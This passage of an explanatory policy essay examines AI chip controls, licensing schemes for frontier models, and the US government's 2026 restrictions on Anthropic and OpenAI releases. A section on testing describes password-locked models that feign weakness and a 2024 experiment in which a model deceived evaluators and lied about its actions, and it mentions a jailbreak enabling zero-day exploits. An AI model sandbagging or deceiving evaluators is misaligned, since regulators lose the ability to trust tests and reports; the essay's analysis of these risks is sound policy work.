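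Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they concede that several technical problems remain, that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that the devices could govern only frontier AI. Weak security in early versions would be a problem because an authority would be most tempted to rely on the technology soon after it arrived.

Any such design would also not affect the chips that companies already own. An H100 server from 2023, for example, can probably run Mistral Large 4 and may keep working for years. Chip licences would therefore do more to control the next generation of frontier training, which needs huge numbers of new chips, than to control the use of models that are already public.

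#### Privacy and abuse

A processor that monitors everything an AI chip does could be well suited to surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments might use such mechanisms to watch citizens or suppress lawful activity, and that companies might lose trade secrets. A government that issued the licences could also refuse them to a newspaper it disliked, or threaten to cut off another country's hospitals in a trade dispute.

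Petrie and colleagues describe several safeguards. The device could confirm, for example, that a model's training stayed below a limit without disclosing the exact figure or any of the data. The design would be open source, so every party could check it for hidden functions. The self-destruct mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Several states might also have to agree before anyone could change the rules.

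These protections are reasonable, but they mostly depend on who controls the updates. If one government can change the rules alone, publishing the code only lets people see what that government is doing. Requiring ten governments to agree would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to a dangerous model, however secure the chip is.

### The chip-security bills in Congress

American legislation is much more modest. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have stayed where they are supposed to be. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could do this through inspections, written declarations by companies or signals from the chips.

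The signal method uses a message's travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signals covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The method could confirm that a chip is in Texas, but O'Gara and colleagues caution that accuracy varies with local networks. The method is therefore less reliable near a border, and a false alarm could disrupt an honest customer.

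The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

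By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that act, as it has every year for half a century. The package also included the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips outside China. The Senate had separately passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fines resulting from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

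The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. With so few extra staff, the department would presumably have to leave most of the checking to exporters.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where accelerators are, was voluntary when the company introduced it in 2025. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it couldn't disable a chip, and that operators with something to hide could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, but it has not announced any penalties. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*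 put the software's coverage at more than 100,000 accelerators, about as many as one leading developer uses for a single frontier training run.

None of these bills would require a licence to run a model. They would help a government find large clusters of chips, which it would need to do to enforce a user rule, but a chip in an approved building in an approved country could still run any model.

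### What partial compliance would achieve

The operator rule would still be useful if some utilities ignored it. In the earlier example of 1,000 infrastructure controllers, a single brake fails 40 times a year, and two brakes with a tenth of their failures in common fail together 4.3 times. If a share *c* of operators comply, the expected number of failures that no brake stops is:

4.3 × c + 40 × (1 − c)

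This is about 8 a year if 90% comply and about 22 if only half do. Each utility that complies makes its own customers safer, whatever the others do. A high compliance rate is also realistic, since the authority knows who the operators are and can return to check.

The user rule would work in much the same way against accidents. If most companies that run powerful models kept them in secure, well-monitored facilities, intruders would steal fewer models and engineers would catch more faults. But the rule would do far less to prevent deliberate harm. Suppose that 10,000 organisations run such models and 20 of them intend to misuse one. Even with 99% compliance, 100 organisations would break the rule, and those 20 would likely be among them. If the authority had an 80% chance of stopping each of the 20 in time, independently of the others, it would miss four on average, and its chance of stopping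 them all would be about 1%.

Experience with export controls suggests that 80% would be optimistic. Chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, and they are much harder to move than model weights. Yet US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The article also describes an investigation that linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, which denies any wrongdoing.

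A narrower user rule that covered only closed frontier models would be more realistic, because a few large companies run these models in data centres that the authority could find and inspect. Compliance could be nearly complete, and the rule would make the models harder to steal and easier to shut down. But it would not affect open-weight models, which Epoch estimated in 2025 were about three months behind the frontier. Hospitals and power companies would therefore have only about three months to prepare before open-weight models matched the capabilities of a new closed model.

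## How a licence for a model or its developer would work

A model licence would apply when a company builds or releases a model. A rule about where models run applies later, so it can do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Licences to train, to release and to be a developer

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) distinguishes a development licence, which a developer would need before training a frontier model, from a deployment licence, which it would need before releasing the model widely. Either licence could apply to a single activity or to the whole company. A licence for an activity would cover one training run or one release, much as regulators approve each new drug separately. A company licence would work more like a banking licence, which a bank needs before it can open but which lets it make loans without asking permission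 for each one.

A company licence would be cheaper to administer and would suit products that change every few weeks. But the authority would be approving the developer's procedures rather than the model. Even careful developers can't always predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a company with excellent procedures could still release a dangerous one. An authority could combine company and model licences by licensing every frontier developer and examining only the most capable models individually.

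The deployment licence is the more familiar kind, but Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why it may not be enough for models that could cause harm on a large scale:

- Someone may steal or leak a model before its release.
- Developers often let their own staff and paid testers use a model first, so it is hard to say when deployment begins.
- A company may never release a model widely. It might keep the model to invent new products, and sell only the products.

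They add that a regulator which oversees training would learn about new models earlier and could update its rules sooner.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 supports the case for licensing development, because it began in an internal test, which a licence that applied only at release would not have covered. A development licence might have helped if it had required the company to monitor its tests as closely as its products.

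Anderljung and colleagues suggest fairly modest conditions for a development licence. Developers would have to protect their models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. Regulating research this early has precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

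Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted safety standards, reliable tests and expert regulators to come first, because premature rules could lock in bad requirements. This condition is sensible but hard to apply to training, because regulators can't test a model before it is trained.

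### One application from start to finish

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme of approval regulation for frontier AI, in which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has reviewed evidence about its safety and approved it. The scheme adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for approving new types of aircraft, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration as the regulator. Suppose a fictional company, Alder, wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell access to it on a website.

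Alder first tells the regulator how much computation it plans to use. The amount reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the model needs approval. If Alder had planned to use slightly less, the regulator could still have called the model in for review, particularly if its design was unusual.

Next, Alder applies for permission to train. It has to describe the model, its training data and its intended users, give a timetable, set out its safety measures, and show that its data centres are secure enough. The most unusual part of the application is a set of forecasts of what the model will be able to do at various points during training. Alder might predict that halfway through, the model will complete 30% to 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Alder has good reason to be accurate, because a forecast that is too high would make it pay for security it doesn't need, and one that is too low could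 lead the regulator to interrupt training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application and grants the authorization.

Halfway through training, the model completes 55% of the hacking tasks. Alder has to revise its later forecasts and will probably need stronger security. If the new forecasts describe a model that the board would not have authorized, the board can pause the run.

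While the model trains, Alder and the regulator agree on a list of safety requirements, called the certification basis, and a plan for testing each one. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are very specific. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Alder's list might cap the rate of harmful answers to a particular set of questions. Because training takes months, doing this work at the same time should shorten the wait before release.

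Alder then runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model, including its weights, and can repeat any of the tests without telling Alder beforehand which ones. It may also have its own tests that no developer has seen. Suppose the model meets every requirement except a limit on helping the public write malicious software. Alder could retrain the model, but would then have to repeat a large sample of the tests it had already passed. Instead, Alder asks for permission to release the model only to cybersecurity companies whose identities it has checked.

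The regulator approves this and issues a deployment card, which lists the conditions of release and makes any other release illegal. Alder must also report harmful incidents, let inspectors in, and give notice before it adjusts the model for safety reasons. The regulator and Alder regularly retest the model, even if it hasn't changed, because users find ways to make an existing model perform better. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to *Certified Safe*, this immediately improved every sufficiently capable model.

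A year later, inspectors find that Alder has been selling access to customers it never checked. The regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke its approval. Alder runs the model on its own servers, so the regulator can end all use of it in a day. In 1937, by contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect a poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 people. If the regulator had allowed Alder to publish the model's weights, revoking the approval would do very little to stop people using the model.

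The scheme's most obvious gap is secret use inside the company. Alder could copy the model on the day training ended and let its own engineers use it months before approval. It could also win approval for one model and then run another. *Certified Safe* lists both as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval regulation needs much more work on them to succeed. It recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and notes that an employee exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

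### Which proposals let the authority say no

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint gives a licensing regime three goals: ensuring that developers meet safety and security objectives, keeping information flowing between licence holders and their regulator, and providing a basis for cooperation between countries. A reporting duty could achieve most of the second goal, and a treaty would do more for the third than any domestic licence. Only the first goal requires an authority that can refuse permission. Smith's suggested conditions resemble those Alder had to meet. They include advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, tests by internal and outside experts, and several checkpoints. But he doesn't specify what result should lead to a refusal.

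Three later American proposals differ mainly on that point. Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, wrote a one-page framework, which Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, and introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* two years later. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from June 2026, would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

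| Proposal | Trigger | Authority | Evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | A new independent oversight body | Information about the models; programmes for testing, risk management, data governance and incident reporting; audits | Implied, but not spelled out |
| 2025 bill | More than 10^26 training operations | The Secretary of Energy | Participation in government tests; code, training data and weights on request | Only if the developer fails to take part or withholds material |
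| OpenAI's 2026 blueprint | The most capable models, with no number given | CAISI | CAISI's tests before release, and the developer's published response | None |

The 2023 framework comes closest to a licence in the full sense. It appears to describe a licence for the company, because its conditions concern the programmes that a developer maintains. But its wording is loose. Under the heading of licensing, it would require companies to "register", which could mean only adding their names to a list. A power to refuse is implied only by the conditions and by the mention of audits for "companies seeking licenses".

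The 2025 bill would not create a licence, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers would pay $1 million for every day a system operated "without government clearance". The bill doesn't require the Secretary of Energy to clear a model before its release. A developer would have to take part in a testing programme and provide what the Secretary requests before it could release its model. The bill sets no pass mark, so a model could perform very badly in the tests and still be released. The Secretary might have some room to delay a release, because the bill doesn't define taking part. An official could argue that a developer that releases its model before the tests finish has not taken part in them.

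The fine comes to at least $365 million a year. That would ruin a start-up, but a company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would lose less than 4% of that income. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The idea of testing first and deciding about licences afterwards has spread to a draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which includes a title whose section headings match those of the 2025 bill almost word for word.

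OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's tests mandatory once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that reproduces the blueprint's text, Khan (2026) observes that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory", since a developer could read a damning report, publish its reply and release the model the same day. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid having a single government censor stand between a company and its customers. But she considers the lack of power to block a release the weakest part of the design for catastrophic risks, because neither a published report nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

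The blueprint would also let a developer go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose the deadline is 60 days and CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days per model, so they can finish four models in time. If all five leading developers submit a model in the same week, the fifth goes on sale untested, and the developers know this when they choose their dates. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, and in this example 30 more days would be enough. American drug law once had a similar weakness. The 1938 Act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress tripled that in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

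### How OpenAI and Microsoft changed their positions

Altman called for licences at the Senate hearing in May 2023 and again in written answers to senators. *Certified Safe* quotes him as supporting licensing requirements of the kind "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts". Two of the six lead contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was also an author, though the paper states that authorship doesn't imply that a person or their employer endorses every claim.

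In May 2025, Altman warned senators against mandatory vetting before release. Taken literally, that warning would also rule out the compulsory tests that OpenAI proposed a year later. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which announced the June plan, calls for a stronger CAISI and a federal framework built on existing state laws. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* again calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI has therefore returned to part of its 2023 position, accepting that the government should test its models before release but not that the government should decide whether they are released.

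Microsoft went further than OpenAI in 2023 by also calling for licences for data centres. It promised to help governments set the threshold, write the conditions and enforce them. In May 2025, Smith urged a hands-off approach. He might still have favoured licences for a handful of models, but it is hard to describe a new regulator with two kinds of licence as hands-off.

But Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, asked for something very close to a deployment licence in June 2026. According to Khan, the plan it published eight days after OpenAI's was modelled on the FAA and would let the government block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests.

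### What an applicant could prove

A developer can prove some things quite well, such as how much computation it used, who had access to the weights and which tests it ran. But a licence would mostly depend on proof that a model will not do certain things, which is much harder to provide.

Suppose Alder tries 3,000 times to get its model to help with a biological weapon and the model refuses every time. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a useful rule of thumb:

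*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 3,000 attempts all fail, Alder can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to 1,000 successes if people make a million such requests. To show a rate below 1 in a million, Alder would need about 3 million attempts with no successes. Computers can run these attempts far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit patients. But the formula only works if the test requests resemble real ones, and attackers deliberately search for wording that gets past the safeguards, which they can then reuse and share.

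A longer list of requirements covers more dangers but also creates more chances for error. Suppose Alder's certification basis has 200 requirements, and each test wrongly fails a safe model one time in 100. If the errors are independent, a model that is safe in every respect passes all 200 tests only about 13% of the time (0.99^200). The regulator could let developers repeat failed tests, but that would also give unsafe models more chances to pass.

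Some requirements are too abstract for a single test. For these, *Certified Safe* suggests a structured argument like those engineers use for railways and submarines. The developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Alder might argue that its model will not help anyone build a weapon because the model refuses such requests, a second program blocks any harmful answers that get through, and staff suspend suspicious accounts. Three layers are better than one, but they may share a weakness, since a request disguised as a chemistry lesson could get past all three.

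Nobody can be sure the list of requirements is complete. *Certified Safe* calls this perhaps the most threatening problem. Aircraft designers have decades of accidents to learn from, but the worst harms from AI may be ones that have never happened, so a regulator that bases its requirements on past incidents could miss them.

#### Tests that models have outgrown

Tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic fields, was for years the most widely used measure of language models. Random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-2-XL, a model from before 2020, scored 32.4%. By 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90%, slightly above the 89.8% estimated for human experts answering questions in their own fields. Once the best models score near the top, an exam can no longer show how far one is ahead of another. *Certified Safe* reports that virtually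 all benchmarks for frontier AI reach this point within a few years.

A licence condition that relies on such a test would soon be useless. If it required models to score below expert level, every new model would fail, including harmless ones. The regulator would have to keep replacing its tests, and a developer that planned its training around last year's tests could reasonably complain.

Tests have not kept up with what legislators want to measure. Khan found in June 2026 that there was still no agreed method for evaluating loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development, and that even tests for cyber, chemical and biological abilities lacked one. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop these methods with the companies. That is practical because the companies have most of the expertise, but it would give them considerable influence over what counts as dangerous.

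#### Models that behave differently under test

A test is also unreliable if the product behaves differently during the test than in normal use. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them but not on the road. An AI developer could do something similar with a "password-locked" model. Researchers have trained such models to imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. Full access to the weights makes this easier to detect, but an inspector would still have to look for it.

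A model might also conceal things without its developer's help. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 experiment in which a language model sometimes deceived its evaluators and lied about what it had done. A regulator therefore can't simply ask a model about its behaviour and trust the answer. Researchers had set up the situation, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would deceive evaluators in a real licensing test. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 U.S. Senate bill lists "scheming behavior", which includes hiding true capabilities, among the incidents its programme would test for, and it calls for blind evaluations where feasible.

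A more realistic test is harder for a model to recognise as a test, but it can do more harm if something goes wrong, as happened at Hugging Face. A regulator that ran realistic tests itself would need a very secure place to run them.

### Why drug approval is only a partial guide

Supporters of approval regulation often compare it to the way the FDA approves drugs. The FDA gained this power because of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine sold in 1937. The manufacturer had tested it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. A simple toxicity test would have found the poison. Once the law required evidence of safety, companies knew roughly what to look for.

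A drug trial is designed to answer a narrow question, with the dose, illness, patients and effect all defined in advance. For example, researchers might randomly assign half of 2,000 adults with high blood pressure to receive a drug, then compare the two groups after 12 weeks. If the drug lowers blood pressure and causes few serious side effects among those who receive it, it will probably do much the same in similar patients, because the body doesn't deliberately alter its response to mislead researchers.

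Drug trials test a particular dose for a particular illness, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The same model may help a child with homework and a criminal with fraud, and the criminal will adapt to whatever safeguards the test confirmed. Clinical trials can also take as long as a decade, whereas developers release a new generation of models every year or two. A ten-year trial of GPT-4 would end long after almost everyone had stopped using the model. Finally, the FDA estimates risk using about a century of data on drugs and the harm they did, and no AI regulator has comparable data.

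The comparison works better for narrow releases. If Alder sells its model only to 50 cybersecurity companies, the regulator knows who will use it and for what, and can test it on the work those companies do. The FDA similarly approves a drug for a particular condition, though doctors may then prescribe it for others. A deployment card would be stricter, because any use outside its conditions would be illegal. An AI regulator could approve a model for one group of users, see what went wrong, and only then consider a wider release. This would give the regulator some of the data it lacks, but companies that earn most of their money from the general public would have to wait for the wider release.

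## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals when, in June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that releases need the government's consent even though no statute requires a licence.

The US government's move to control model releases began with an Anthropic model called Mythos. In April 2026, the company warned that Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software, including zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about yet. Such a model could help a hospital find and repair weaknesses in its computers, or help a criminal break in. Who gets the model first matters a great deal, because defenders who have it a month before everyone else can repair some of the flaws before attackers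 start looking.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order that he did sign, on 2 June, as a scaled-back version. The text, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review for the models that do well in it. For the fictional developer Alder, the review would work like this:

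1. Alder asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model crosses the threshold.
3. If it does, Alder can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
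4. Alder and the government choose those partners together.
5. Alder releases the model to the public. The order sets no date or condition for this step.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order therefore limits how long the government can have the model before the partners do, but not how long the partners can have it before the public does.

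The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to train for and avoids giving attackers a list of methods that work. But officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so Alder might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning by how much. Nobody outside the government could check whether a rival's similar model had been treated the same way.

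The order has even less detail on trusted partners. Their purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order includes no eligibility rules and no way for an organisation to apply. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. But there are so many small utilities that most would probably benefit only indirectly, when a partner finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate that work.

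The administration insisted that all this was voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The review therefore creates no power to block a release, but another clause preserves any authority the agencies already have under other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the system it set up. The Commerce Department already had the power to control exports, and it used that power ten days later.

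### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company would now need a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

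Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice. A company can block internet addresses in Canada, but a Canadian who works in Ohio has an American address. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls because they wanted Fable off the market altogether.

Lutnick gave no specific reason. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard (a jailbreak). With it, a user could apparently get the model to find zero-days and write working code to exploit them. The law firm Mayer Brown writes on Mondaq that an American company had reportedly warned senior officials about the jailbreak, and Transformer names Amazon as the apparent source. The official quoted by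 Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

This is a reasonable case for a short pause. A model with safeguards that anyone can get past is about as dangerous as one without them, and attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders fix during the pause. But the case depends on how well the jailbreak worked and how much more a hacker could do with Fable than with models already on sale, and the government published nothing about either. The pause also took the models away from defenders, including those in allied countries.

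Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, was one of the customers who lost access. It sued the US government on 23 June, claiming that losing Fable threatened its survival. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, "like OpenAI", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

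On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 after deciding that there were adequate safeguards against the model reaching the wrong people. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Lutnick did not explain the phrase.

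Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement, even though Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity. This follows the executive order's logic that a few dozen known companies running and defending critical infrastructure can safely use a stronger model than the general public can.

Four days later, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The company could offer Fable to everyone again, 18 days after the first letter. Legion then dropped its lawsuit (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so the case ended without a ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

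### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. BIS can do this if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The notice, known as an "is informed" letter, is confidential and addressed to one company.

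The directive depends on the idea that Anthropic exports something when a foreign national uses its model. Exports can happen within the US. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to China. But the rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national. Somebody who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights, code or design.

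*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers it a stretch to call this a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely is not an export of that software, as long as they don't receive the technology or the source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

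The Commerce Department's best reply is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the new model some of the original's abilities without the weights. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to reverse engineering ordinary software. The regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to something like its source code. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

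Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This would apply to an answer that explained how to make a missile part, but it doesn't fit Lutnick's letter, which covered the whole model, including answers that contained no such information. The directive had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them may work directly with the weights, and access to weights probably is a release.

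According to Mayer Brown, BIS had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The existing rule closest to what Trump's officials wanted to do was the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting weights, but they chose not to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The military-intelligence provision also fits the directive poorly, because it concerns spies in a short list of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including Legion's Canadian developers. Mayer Brown accepts that Russian or Chinese intelligence services might well want these models, but it found no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide licence requirement. Six days after the directive, a congressional letter made a similar point, calling the directive a significant new use of export powers (Office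 of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Other laws might not have worked better. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services under its sanctions powers, but the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. BIS could instead publish a technical threshold that applied to every developer, so companies would at least know which models worried the government. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category in the export rules that would suit such a threshold.

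### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Rothrock's question about OpenAI was answered three days later, on 26 June, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The partial exemption for Mythos came the same day. Altman announced the limited launch on social media as "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Bloomberg counted 20 partners, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

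Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that it sent a list. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) also described the customers as approved by the administration. If the report of Altman's remarks is accurate, the government was giving permission as well as receiving information.

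OpenAI did not want this to become the "long-term default" and called it a temporary step while the government worked out a repeatable process. On 8 July, after 12 days in which only the partners had access to the model, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the green light formalised government approval of releases. "Formalised" is too strong for something the public learned about from a news report. The article's main argument is stronger. No published rule stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone, but two weeks earlier it had seen Anthropic lose two models after declining to pause a release. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether it would have agreed without that example. It was already showing the government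 its plans, and it may have shared the officials' worries about hacking.

In October, Pentagon official Emil Michael explicitly threatened in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Michael also belongs to Trump's new AI task force. His threat will make it hard for AI companies to treat government requests as optional.

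### The unpublished framework

The agencies appear to have met their August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

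A month later, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the rules to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A company that knows how long a review takes and what reviewers look for can plan its launch around the review and fix problems early. A small developer might learn both only after announcing a release date.

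The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know which models it covers, who has access to it or whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

The good reasons for keeping the benchmark's questions secret don't apply to the procedure. The White House could publish its deadlines and its rules for choosing partners without revealing any of the hacking tasks. Driving examiners similarly don't publish the route of each test, but learners know how to apply, what the examiner will assess and how many mistakes they can make and still pass.

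In the autumn the administration's public policy became milder. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on safety controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from June's order. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Michael belongs to. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

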